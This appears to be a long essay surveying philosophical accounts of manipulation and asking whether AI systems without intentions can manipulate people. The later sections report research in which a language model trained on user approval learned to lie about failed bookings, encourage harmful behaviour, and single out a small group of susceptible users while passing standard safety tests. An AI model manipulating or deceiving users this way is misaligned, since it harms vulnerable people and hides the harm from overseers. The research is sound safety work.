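The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, to illustrate the trickery account. Iago deceives Othello into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Othello's belief is false, and his jealousy is unwarranted because Desdemona has not betrayed him. Iago also misdirects Othello's attention by telling him to notice how hard Desdemona pleads for Cassio, her supposed lover. She does plead for Cassio, but her reasons are innocent, and Othello mistakes her pleading for evidence of an affair. Checking only whether Iago's statements were true would miss much of his manipulation.

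The trickery account helps to identify which emotional appeals are manipulative, a question that the idea of bypassing reason left open. Noggle gives the example of someone who describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" rather than manipulation because it works through feeling but moves the listener towards an appropriate response. Of the two chatbots that frightened a sleepless user, only the one that exaggerated the danger was manipulative by this test.

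However, a persuader can exploit an emotion that is appropriate. Suppose a salesman visits a widow in the week of her husband's funeral because he expects her to buy more readily. Her grief is neither mistaken nor excessive, so a defender of the trickery account has to find the mistake elsewhere. It might lie in her desire for the product, which grief may strengthen without giving her any reason to buy it. The experiments on sadness and spending suggest that this can happen. But if the product would comfort her, it is harder to say what mistake she has made.

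Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a politician who makes sexist comments to provoke his opponents. Their anger is reasonable, but expressing it puts off undecided voters, as he had planned. Klenk also doubts that manipulators usually aim at mistakes. A cafeteria manager who places salad at eye level wants students to eat salad, and may not care whether they choose it for a bad reason. Most sellers probably also want a sale and don't care how the customer decides. A defender of the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes could answer this second objection by requiring only that the influence works by producing a mistake, whether or not anyone intended one.

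### Self-interest and whose standard counts

Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her fictional examples, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that approving torture and invading Iraq will help him win re-election. If Bush approves them for that reason, he is much too self-interested and feels too little guilt, and Rove knows this. Barnhill still thinks Rove has only given Bush information and advice, not manipulated him. But the father whose guilt trip made his daughter cancel her travel plans does manipulate her, by making her less self-interested than she should be.

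Barnhill defines manipulation as influence that makes people fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or probably not in the particular case. Barnhill qualifies the self-interest clause because manipulation sometimes benefits its target. For example, a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine manipulates him in his own interest.

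She reaches this clause partly through an example about passing emotions. Suppose Rove motivates Bush by reminding him that his opponent went to Princeton, a rival of Bush's own university. Barnhill finds this manipulative if Bush feels a hot malice he cannot fully control, but not if he has a settled rivalry he can control. She explains that acting on uncontrolled malice is not usually in anyone's interest.

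The clause gives plausible results in these cases, but it depends heavily on Barnhill's judgement that Rove's re-election advice was not manipulative. A simpler explanation for that judgement may be that Rove told Bush something that Rove believed to be true about a goal Bush already had, and let him decide. If so, the example is about honest information rather than self-interest.

Another dispute is whether the mental state must actually be faulty, or only faulty in the manipulator's opinion. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle originally chose the manipulator's opinion as the standard. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, so there may be no objective standard for emotions. If the target's own standard were used instead, people who didn't know it could not tell whether they were manipulating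 her. Noggle's choice also makes manipulation resemble lying, since he thinks people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it turns out to be true. On this view, a racist who stirs up racial fears does not act manipulatively if he sincerely considers those fears appropriate.

Werner argues that Noggle's original account excuses the wrong people. He imagines a man, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people's ideal condition is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon never manipulates anyone while pursuing his own interests, however much he deceives people or plays on their feelings. Werner also imagines a racist school principal who thinks a student ought to remain uneducated but, out of professional habit, treats her with respect and helps her learn. The principal is moving her away from what he considers her ideal condition, so the account seems to imply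 that he is manipulating her. Noggle could reply that someone acting from habit is not trying to lead her astray, but that doesn't help with Egon, whose influence is fully deliberate.

Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which manipulating someone means actually making their mental state worse. Werner finds it odd that, on this view, one person could manipulate another into an attitude that both sincerely consider ideal. In 2018 Noggle suggested using the manipulator's standard to judge whether an individual is guilty of manipulation, and an objective standard for public policy, such as whether to let doctors use nudges. Werner worries that this would give "manipulation" two unconnected meanings.

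But the two uses serve different purposes. A regulator who wants to protect customers from groundless panic has to decide whether they have grounds to panic. Whether the seller believed in the danger mainly affects how much the seller is to blame.

### Failing to respond to reasons

Some philosophers define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons. In 2015 Hanna suggested that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On Renzo's account, manipulators undermine people's responses to their reasons, which can happen even when people make the right choice. If a recruiter flatters someone into accepting a job that is good for her, Renzo can still say that the recruiter manipulated her, because she made the right choice for the wrong reason.

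Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, sets out Gorin's definition, one person manipulates another by influencing them deliberately and without coercion, if at least one of these conditions also holds:

- The manipulator believes that the other person lacks sufficient reason to do what the manipulator wants.
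- The manipulator believes that the other person has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by it.
- The manipulator is motivated by that reason, but leads the other person to act for a different one.
- The manipulator uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music or a powerful default setting.

This definition covers manipulation that relies on good arguments. In one of Gorin's examples, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence in order to get him to kill himself. Jacques considers the arguments carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James does not impair Jacques's reasoning, but uses it for a purpose unrelated to any reason Jacques has.

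Gorin's definition is so broad that it includes innocent cases. Cohen points out that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder doesn't reliably track reasons. The condition about motivation is also hard to apply. Under it, a shop assistant who recommends a coat that suits the customer, but only for the commission, would be manipulating the customer.

In Cohen's example of the difficulty, David wants to meet a friend of Dina's and hopes that Dina will bring her to a party. If Dina asks whether she should go and David truthfully mentions some useful people she would meet, Cohen sees no manipulation. But if David knows that Dina is attracted to him and approaches her to give the same advice, Cohen thinks this is manipulative. Gorin's definition doesn't explain why it matters who started the conversation, so people have to recognise the manipulation before they can tell which condition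 to apply.

Definitions based on reasons have to specify which reasons count, as in the case of the lonely man who talks to a chatbot until three in the morning. If Othello's reasons depend on what he believes, he has a reason to distrust Desdemona once he believes Iago, and he responds to it. Iago would then have changed Othello's reasons without interfering with his response to them. This suggests that the relevant reasons depend on the facts rather than on his beliefs. But the facts give Bush both a self-interested reason to approve torture and a moral reason to refuse. Whether Rove's advice interferes with Bush's response to his reasons depends on which kind counts. Gorin avoids part of this problem by referring to the manipulator's beliefs, but that brings back the difficulty about Egon.

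### Manipulation as pressure

Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't seem to involve tricks. When a friend threatens to sulk, the target may correctly believe that he will. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a medical example in 1986. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient does not take a drug. The patient is not convinced that taking it is best, but feels intimidated and agrees because this seems likely to lead to a better relationship with the doctor. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward and difficult. Faden and her co-authors place this between rational persuasion and coercion, and call it manipulation.

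The example suggests a scale on which rational persuasion applies no pressure, coercion applies the most, and manipulation lies between them. This helps explain why people can manipulate others openly, and why those who care more about approval can be easier to manipulate. The physician's displeasure might mean nothing to one patient and a great deal to another.

Cohen argues that the amount of pressure does not separate manipulation from coercion. Suppose a gang member threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes. Now suppose instead that a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers you a million dollars for them. You might find the money much harder to resist than the threat, but most people would call the threat coercion and the offer, at most, manipulation. Some manipulation involves no pressure at all, such as mentioning an option first because that makes people more likely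 to choose it.

This second criticism does not refute most pressure accounts because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most of their supporters claim only that some manipulation consists of pressure. But if trickery and pressure can each be enough for manipulation, someone still needs to explain why the same term applies to such different things.

### Playing on a supposed weakness

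In 1978 Joel Rudinow began with the idea that people manipulate others by deception, pressure or playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist, so his final definition mentions only deception and playing on a weakness.

Rudinow's main example is Jones, who is about to leave for his weekly poker game after two weeks of late nights away from home. His wife wants him to stay, so she begins to seduce him. Jones accuses her of trying to manipulate him, since neither of them thinks she is interested in sex, and she admits it at once. She hides nothing and makes no threat, but she uses a desire she expects he cannot resist.

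Rudinow's account fits influence based on inferred vulnerabilities unusually well. Jones's wife didn't have to create his desire, just as a persuader who waits for someone to become lonely or frightened doesn't have to create those states. The grieving widow's emotion can be appropriate and still make her easier to influence. Rudinow's account also covers "supposed" weaknesses, so a company that wrongly infers that a customer is lonely and tries to use her loneliness to sell her something has still attempted manipulation, even if she was content. The accuracy of the inference can affect whether the attempt succeeds, but not whether it counts as an attempt at manipulation.

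Weakness is hard to define. Barnhill notes that guilt trips may exploit low self-esteem, but may also exploit tender-heartedness, which many people would call a virtue. She defines a weakness as a trait or psychological disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest. But this definition relies on the same ideals as the trickery account, and Barnhill concludes that the two approaches are more or less equivalent.

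Her most useful addition is the "contextual weakness", a disposition that usually serves a person well but works against them in a particular situation. In one of her examples, a politician overwhelms listeners with acronyms and obscure programmes, then shows them a chart with a single red line pointing down. Wanting a simple explanation is normally sensible, but the politician has turned it into a weakness. A wish for company is also healthy, but it can work against a person when someone offers company in order to sell something. The concept helps extend Rudinow's idea from lasting traits to passing emotional states.

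A person can respond to someone's weakness without playing on it. A nurse who speaks more softly to a scared patient takes his fear into account but doesn't use it to make him agree to anything. Without this distinction, anyone who adapts to another person's difficulties might count as a manipulator under Rudinow's definition.

### Yielding to pressure as a mistake

Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation combines elements of deception and coercion. Many real cases fit this description, as when a teenager exaggerates how badly classmates will treat a friend if he refuses to smoke. But some cases involve only one of these elements. Classmates who really will reject the friend can pressure him without deceiving him, and someone can misdirect a person's attention without pressuring them.

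In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle offers a different way to unite trickery and pressure. His Mistake Account treats all manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery induces a faulty mental state, while manipulative pressure induces akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement.

Suppose a patient judges that refusing a drug would be better for him than taking it by 10 points, before he considers his doctor's reaction. If the doctor's displeasure would make refusing worse by 15 points, yielding is sensible. If it would make refusing worse by only 4 points, refusing is still better by 6. A patient who understands this and gives in anyway, perhaps because he can't face the doctor's frown, acts akratically. Yielding is a mistake whenever the pressure is too weak to outweigh the advantage of refusing, and Noggle counts pressure as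 manipulative only when it works through such a mistake.

The Mistake Account covers open guilt trips and nagging as well as Iago's lies, and explains why a small penalty can have a large effect. It also separates manipulative pressure from ordinary bargaining, in which someone changes the incentives enough to make agreement worthwhile. But it gives an awkward result in the physician case that inspired the pressure accounts. The patient agreed to take the drug partly to improve his relationship with the doctor. If the patient reasonably thought the relationship was worth more than avoiding the drug, he made no mistake, and on Noggle's account the doctor's pressure did not manipulate him.

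Cohen's main objection is similar and uses an example from Barnhill. You and your partner are discussing a camping trip that you don't want to take, and your partner calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" They cheer, and you agree because disappointing them would be worse than going. Cohen thinks your partner has clearly manipulated you, even though you understood what your partner was doing and made a sensible choice.

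Barnhill sets this example aside because she thinks the partner manipulated the situation rather than the person, and she admits she has no account that covers both. Noggle could make the same distinction. The distinction would matter little to the reluctant camper, and Cohen thinks it is hard to maintain because so much discussion of manipulation now concerns nudges, which work by arranging the situation.

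In another of Cohen's cases, you can't make up your mind, although everyone can see which option you consider best. A friend who worries that you will miss the chance hurries and irritates you until you shout that you will take it. The friend pressured you into the choice you already thought best, so you did not act against your better judgment. Cohen adds that giving in to others is sometimes healthy even when it does not seem strictly rational, because we need to get along and others often notice what we miss.

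Cohen also doubts that trickery always involves a mistake. He describes a beggar who follows a family and asks the father for money only once they have entered an expensive chocolate shop. The father can spare the money and wants to set an example for his children, so he gives. If the beggar had asked a minute earlier, in the street, the father would have walked past. Cohen thinks the beggar manipulated the father, even though the father acted on his own values and made no mistake. The beggar relied only on timing. This judgment is less certain than the one in the camping example, because someone could reasonably think that the beggar just chose a good moment to ask.

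The camping example shows that manipulative pressure does not always produce akrasia. Akrasia may still explain many cases in which people give in to nagging or temptation and immediately regret it. It applies less easily to strong emotional states, which may change what people judge best instead of making them act against their judgement. A person who accepts an offer while aroused or afraid may fully endorse that choice at the time. Noggle would then have to show that the emotion or desire was faulty, which raises the question of whose standard counts.

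### Doing without a definition

Every definition so far has plausible counterexamples, and some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no strict definition. In 1995 Felicia Ackerman argued that many conditions bear on whether an influence is manipulative, including shrewdness, ulterior motives, deceptiveness and making it awkward to refuse. She thought that no single condition was necessary or sufficient, and that no rule specified which combinations were enough. Barnhill found this view tempting, though she proposed an account of her own.

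Cohen has developed the idea further. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, argues that rational persuasion and other forms of influence are usually so intertwined that contrasting them cannot identify manipulation. As features of an influence change, people reach a point at which they begin to see the influencer as operating the other person like a machine. Cohen calls this metaphor "mechanification". He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence is closer to a typical case the more of the relevant features it has, although none of them is necessary. Cohen lists ten:

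- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- influencing the target for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a larger plan
- using influence where people would not normally expect much of it

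This list helps with cases that divide the other accounts. Iago has nearly all the features, while the physician has fewer but still puts pressure on a vulnerable patient. Cohen also describes a grumpy man who knows the way to the market but tells a passer-by that he has "no clue", to avoid a conversation. The passer-by has a false belief as a result, so on Noggle's account the man has manipulated him. Cohen disagrees, because the man wanted only to be left alone and had no interest in how the passer-by's mind worked. A cluster concept can also explain why people disagree about mild cases such as the beggar, which have only some of the features.

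The disadvantage is that the list has no weights or threshold. If a seller sees a friendly conversation and a customer sees someone operating her like a machine, Cohen can explain their disagreement but has no formula for settling it. Including people's expectations also brings back a problem from the hidden-influence account, where a tactic could seem less manipulative merely because it had become common.

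In 2022 Barnhill proposed a more practical approach to many questions in applied ethics. People should identify the feature of an influence that makes them suspect manipulation, then ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable, without first agreeing on a definition. In the physician's case, they could ask whether a patient's fear of upsetting his doctor should affect which drugs he takes. In the widow's case, they could ask whether a salesman should use her grief to choose when to visit. Neither question requires deciding whether manipulation works by trickery or pressure. Sophie Gibert similarly argues that people can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

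This approach avoids many disputes over unusual examples, but without a definition, calling an influence manipulative no longer explains what is wrong with it, and each troubling feature needs its own moral argument. Researchers who count manipulative messages and legislators who want to ban them still need a rule for which messages qualify. Sunstein doubts that any precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks an approximate one is enough for the law if it picks out the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

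## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation depend on what the manipulator believes or intends. Gorin's conditions concern the manipulator's beliefs about the other person's reasons, and Noggle's original account uses the manipulator's own standards. Software can influence people even when neither the software nor anyone who built it has such beliefs or intentions.

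Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker of a companion app uses software to test four messages, written by a language model, on customers who are about to cancel. Of these customers, 4% stay after a plain confirmation, 6% after a list of features they have not used, 8% after a countdown on an offer that never expires, and 9% after "Your companion will be so sad without you." The software starts by showing the four messages equally often and ends up showing the last one to almost everyone, because it retains the most customers. Nobody at the company chose to make customers feel guilty, and perhaps nobody has read the message. If the software also records the time, it may settle on the sad message for people who cancel after midnight, without ever estimating that they are lonely.

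The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour. If a person deliberately chose a message that makes users feel guilty, most people would call the message manipulative. Philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulative when an algorithm selects it.

### People who manipulate without meaning to

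Human manipulators do not always know that they are manipulating. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who feels neglected by some of her relatives and gives them lavish gifts. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and in Manne's telling this seems to be the purpose of the gifts, although Joan does not consciously intend it. Manne even thinks people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to.

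Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about how to do it. The manipulator need not be aware of that aim. This view also helps explain how young children can seem manipulative before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds.

These examples suggest that manipulators need not consciously intend to lead anyone astray. But Joan wants something from her relatives, and Baron's manipulator still has an aim. Neither case shows that something without aims could manipulate, so it matters whether a target such as "fewer cancellations" counts as the software's aim or only the company's.

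### Manipulation without intention

On one view, manipulation requires an intention, so software cannot manipulate, and people who complain that an algorithm is manipulating them are speaking loosely about its designers. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post presenting the argument of *Manipulative Machines* by Jessica Pepp and colleagues, gives an example that does not fit this explanation. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to recommend interesting videos and adverts, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After training, the algorithm shows Americans far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside adverts for guns. Some viewers sympathise and others are horrified, but both groups keep watching. The engineer did not expect this, so it is hard to say that the engineer manipulated them.

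The opposite option is to drop intention from the definition and count any influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making as manipulation. This definition is far too broad. In an example from the Cardiff post, Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reason, but has not manipulated him.

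Pepp and colleagues therefore add that a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if it exists partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks as it does, but the algorithm recommends the videos partly because they keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to. Biologists give a similar explanation for why some orchids resemble female wasps. The resemblance attracted male wasps, which spread the pollen, though no one intended it.

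On this account, the cancellation message becomes manipulative only as the test proceeds. At first the software shows all four messages equally often, so the guilt message appears by chance, but once the results come in, the software shows it because it works. A customer who cancels on the first day may feel the same guilt as one who cancels a month later, yet the software has manipulated only the later customer. One reason to distinguish them is that the later customer's experience is part of a pattern that will continue until someone stops it. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* makes the same distinction between accidental influence and influence that is explained by what a system optimises for, whether or not anyone intended it.

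A weakness of the account is that it still relies on the idea of bypassing reason, which is hard to define. A radio station's software may keep playing a catchy song because listeners stay tuned without thinking about it. That seems to meet both of the account's conditions, but few people would call it manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia groups Pepp and colleagues with Sven Nyholm as philosophers who say full manipulation requires intention but accept that technologies manipulate in a looser sense. Nyholm calls this "manipulation-like" influence. The Cardiff post goes further and treats the algorithm as literally the manipulator. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether a rule against manipulation already covers software or has to be extended to it, though it matters little to the customer who feels guilty.

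### Indifference to reasons

Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* defines manipulation by a lack of concern rather than an intention to mislead. On his account, a person acts manipulatively when they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons for doing so. They would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons, though they need not consciously think this. The definition covers many parents and nudgers, who may care a great deal about people's reasons but choose methods that do not reveal them. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition.

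Klenk first called this "carelessness". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he says he now prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made readers picture lazy people rather than clever schemers. Iago, for example, plans with great care, but he chooses none of his methods in order to reveal reasons to Othello. Klenk compares manipulation to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

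The message-testing software seems to fit this account, since it selects messages only by how many customers stay. It would still fit if the list of unused features had kept the most customers, even though that list gives customers a relevant reason to stay. On Klenk's account, then, the fault lies in the method of selection rather than the appeal to guilt, and most commercial testing of messages would share it. A company could avoid the charge by changing how the software measures success, for example by counting a message as successful only if customers could afterwards say correctly what they would lose by cancelling.

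It is less clear that software can be indifferent at all. A falling rock does not care about a hiker's reasons, but nobody would accuse it of disregarding them. Klenk once argued that technology is inherently manipulative because it cannot care about our reasons. In a later note he was no longer sure, because this inability might instead mean that neither "manipulative" nor "non-manipulative" applies to technology.

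The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a variant that avoids this difficulty by looking at the designer. On this view, an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing users manipulatively. But suppose two companies release identical software that sends identical guilt messages. One tested its software thoroughly but happened to miss the problem, and the other did no testing. It would be strange if only the second company's customers had been manipulated. The designer's negligence is a better guide to blame than to whether customers were manipulated.

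### What happened to the person influenced

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is the manipulator's, from manipulated behaviour, which is the target's. Someone could then be manipulated without a manipulator. He defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour that is explained, in the right way, by an injustice.

Klenk asks readers to imagine that Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Othello's jealousy would have the same origin and he would have the same complaint, whatever was going on inside Iago, if anything. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect Desdemona, his belief would have been just as false, but he would not have been manipulated. And if Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still object to how Iago had led him to a true belief.

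The injustice has to explain the behaviour in the right way. Klenk borrows an example from David Enoch in which a kidnapper locks someone in a cellar with little except a piano, and the captive comes to love playing it. An injustice is part of the history of this love, but the captive could have developed it in similar circumstances without being kidnapped, so Klenk does not count it as manipulated.

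This account implies that a system without intentions can manipulate, because some injustices have no present perpetrator. For instance, a group may lack the words to describe how others mistreat it, even though no one is now keeping those words from it. But the account also has surprising results. Klenk concludes that low underpasses manipulate the citizens they stop from reaching a public beach, though it would be more natural to say that the underpasses shut them out. Handing money to a robber is also behaviour explained by an injustice, so the account would count it as manipulated too. Klenk could accept this, since he allows elsewhere that coercion may be a form of manipulation, but the term would then cover much more than it usually does.

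Applying the account to the cancellation message also requires knowing whether customers have a right not to be made to feel guilty when they leave. If they do, the message is already unjust, and calling the result manipulation adds little to the case against it. Definitions of manipulation as wrongful influence have the same problem.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Engineers need a definition of manipulation by AI that they can test. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes possible definitions in terms of four factors and finds difficulties with each.

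A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward, the score that training pushes it to raise. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn the rewarded behaviour. It is also not necessary, because language models can pick up manipulative ways of talking from novels and websites without any reward for influencing anyone.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not imply consciousness. The definition separates a guilt message that appears once by chance from one that appears reliably because it works. One proposed test is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. The cancellation software would pass, because it would drop the guilt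 message if customers stopped responding to it. But the software only counts responses, so passing the test is weak evidence of planning, though it may be good evidence that the influence is not accidental.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, since they class open influence as either persuasion or coercion. Zaire, the marketing expert who saw through the baby adverts, is a counterexample. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

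To tell whether a system has harmed someone, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing people with how they were before does not work, because people change anyway, often for the better. Researchers have instead tried to estimate how someone's preferences would have shifted without the system. But "without the system" could mean a random feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and the result differs for each. Someone also has to judge which changes are bad.

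### When a system has an incentive to change someone's mood

A causal influence diagram is a drawing in which arrows connect a system's actions, the things they affect and the reward. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action through that thing to its reward. For a person's mood, the path is:

system's action → user's emotional state → reward

Training encourages a system to induce a mood only if the system's output affects the user's mood and that mood affects the reward. If a film recommendation saddens a user but her sadness has no effect on the reward, the sadness is a side effect that training does not encourage. If her mood affects the reward but the system cannot change it, the reward may favour detecting the mood and timing or matching output to it, but not altering it. For example, software that chooses when to send a fixed, neutral reminder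 may only need to detect when people are receptive.

The length of time over which training counts rewards can also matter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a companion app's chatbot is rewarded for each message a user sends, and that one user will send 30 messages tomorrow if she is lonely and 20 if she is not. Today the chatbot can encourage her to call a friend or suggest that her friends do not understand her.

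| Reply | Messages today | Chance she is lonely tomorrow | Expected messages tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages her to call a friend | 10 | 20% | 22 | 32 |
| Suggests that her friends do not understand her | 8 | 60% | 26 | 34 |

If the chance that she is lonely tomorrow is p, the expected number of messages tomorrow is 30p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 10p. Training that counts only today's messages favours the call to a friend, which yields 10 messages today, while isolating her yields 8. Isolating her loses two messages today but adds four tomorrow, so training that counts both days favours it even if nobody writes "make users lonely" in the program.

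Designers can sometimes remove the incentive by restricting what the system can do, penalising it for influencing people, or calculating the reward as if its replies had no effect on the user's mood. With the last method, if the calculation used a 30% chance of loneliness after either reply, the expected number of messages tomorrow would be 23 in both cases, and the totals would be 33 for the call to a friend and 31 for the alternative. Her mood might still change, but the training would no longer reward the chatbot for making her lonely.

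A path in the diagram does not show whether the influence is good or bad. If contented users sent more messages than lonely ones, the same diagram would describe a system with an incentive to cheer people up. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless without an incentive to change what students believe. They also warn that it is often unclear how to draw the diagram, because a person's beliefs, moods and preferences are not neatly separate. As of 2023, nobody had applied the method to language models.

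### Models trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would lead a model to exploit such incentives without instructions to do so. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the model using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. The roughly 128,000 opening situations covered therapy-like conversations, ticket bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions.

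When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When a booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background text hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' text suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that this result did not depend on telling the model that the users were gullible.

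This selective behaviour was hard to detect. Even if the model had behaved harmfully with every susceptible user, the harm would have appeared in only 2% of conversations. On standard tests for toxicity and for flattering agreement with users, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original. Adding safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked people out of making them more often.

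Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and often supported deceiving users for their supposed benefit. This could reflect a paternalistic intention, but the reasoning a model writes does not always reflect what produced its answer. Training may have favoured harmful replies and left the model to generate excuses for them. The researchers do not draw a firm conclusion about intent.

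The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward harm. The results are therefore good evidence of what training can do if some people respond this way, but not of how many would. The susceptible users differed from the others in dependence, which is a lasting trait rather than a passing mood. Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, and when the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and did not produce much more harm. So the experiments did not test slow isolation of the kind in the companion example.

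Later work removes one of these gaps but changes the question, because the developers chose the system's goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports that Sabour and colleagues gave conversational agents hidden objectives and found that the agents could steer users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about which tactics to use. This resembles Baron's combination of an aim with recklessness about how to achieve it, except that the developers have the aim and the model finds the method.

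### Who is answerable

Deciding that software can manipulate people does not settle who should be held responsible when it does. Pepp and colleagues call the algorithm the manipulator, but an algorithm cannot apologise or pay compensation. According to Cardiff University's post, companies therefore have to take precautions before release, whatever their engineers intended. Carroll and colleagues also argue that describing a system as having intent does not excuse its designers.

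If manipulation requires intention, the maker of the companion app did not manipulate anyone while it was unaware of the guilt message, though customers could still accuse it of carelessness. The company loses that defence once a manager reads the message, sees why it works and leaves it running. It is then using guilt knowingly, which counts as manipulation even on the strictest account. Nyholm's category of "manipulation-like" influence leads to the same result, because whether the company is guilty of full manipulation still depends on what its people know and intend.

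On Klenk's indifference account, the company becomes responsible earlier, when it decides to select messages by retention alone. On his injustice account, we can tell that the customer was wronged but not who is to blame, and he acknowledges that this can leave a gap in responsibility. He replies that inventors and companies can still be to blame, just as officers can be when their soldiers are not, but he thinks it is more important to ask who should prevent such influence in future.

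*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for a system's intention, including its designers, the product's purpose, the user and the foreseeable effects. Looking at foreseeable effects works like a negligence test and is the easiest approach to apply to trained systems, although some laws require proof of intent. Since the 2024 experiments, a company that trains a chatbot on users' approval can hardly claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

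It is harder to say how much care is enough. A company that ran only the standard tests would have missed the harm to the 2% of users who were susceptible. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, where the harmful behaviour is most likely to show. Outsiders usually cannot do this, because only the developer has those conversations.

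## Autonomy and the wrong of manipulation

To hold a company responsible for manipulating people, one has to explain why manipulation is wrong. The usual explanation is that it undermines autonomy, which means governing one's choices by one's own values and reasons. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether influence through emotion undermines autonomy.

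### Conceptions of autonomy

Harry Frankfurt holds that people are autonomous when they identify with the desires that move them. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) explains that they must want the desire to lead to action, and want this wholeheartedly. A man who smokes while wishing that his craving did not move him does not act autonomously, but one who is content to want to smoke may. It does not matter to Frankfurt where the desire came from. If an app makes a user lonely and then offers her a subscription, she still chooses autonomously on this view, as long as she wholeheartedly endorses her wish to buy it.

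But a hypnotist could implant the endorsement along with the desire. In *Much Ado About Truth*, Martin and Strudler (2012) imagine a dog lover whose wife, a neuroscientist, hates dogs. She secretly implants just enough new desires to make him wholeheartedly give his schnauzer to the pound. Martin and Strudler think that if he found out, he would feel alienated from his wish to give the dog away, but would not know what he really wanted, because he would have no other set of values to judge by.

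John Christman therefore looks at how a desire developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he counts a desire as authentic if the person would not be alienated from it after reflecting critically on its history. Alienation can mean judging the desire negatively or having negative feelings about it. If the subscriber learns that the app waited until she was lonely, and now feels used and wants her money back, her desire for the subscription fails this test. The test also covers open manipulation. The daughter who cancelled her trip to New York knew how her father had made her feel guilty, and may have resented it.

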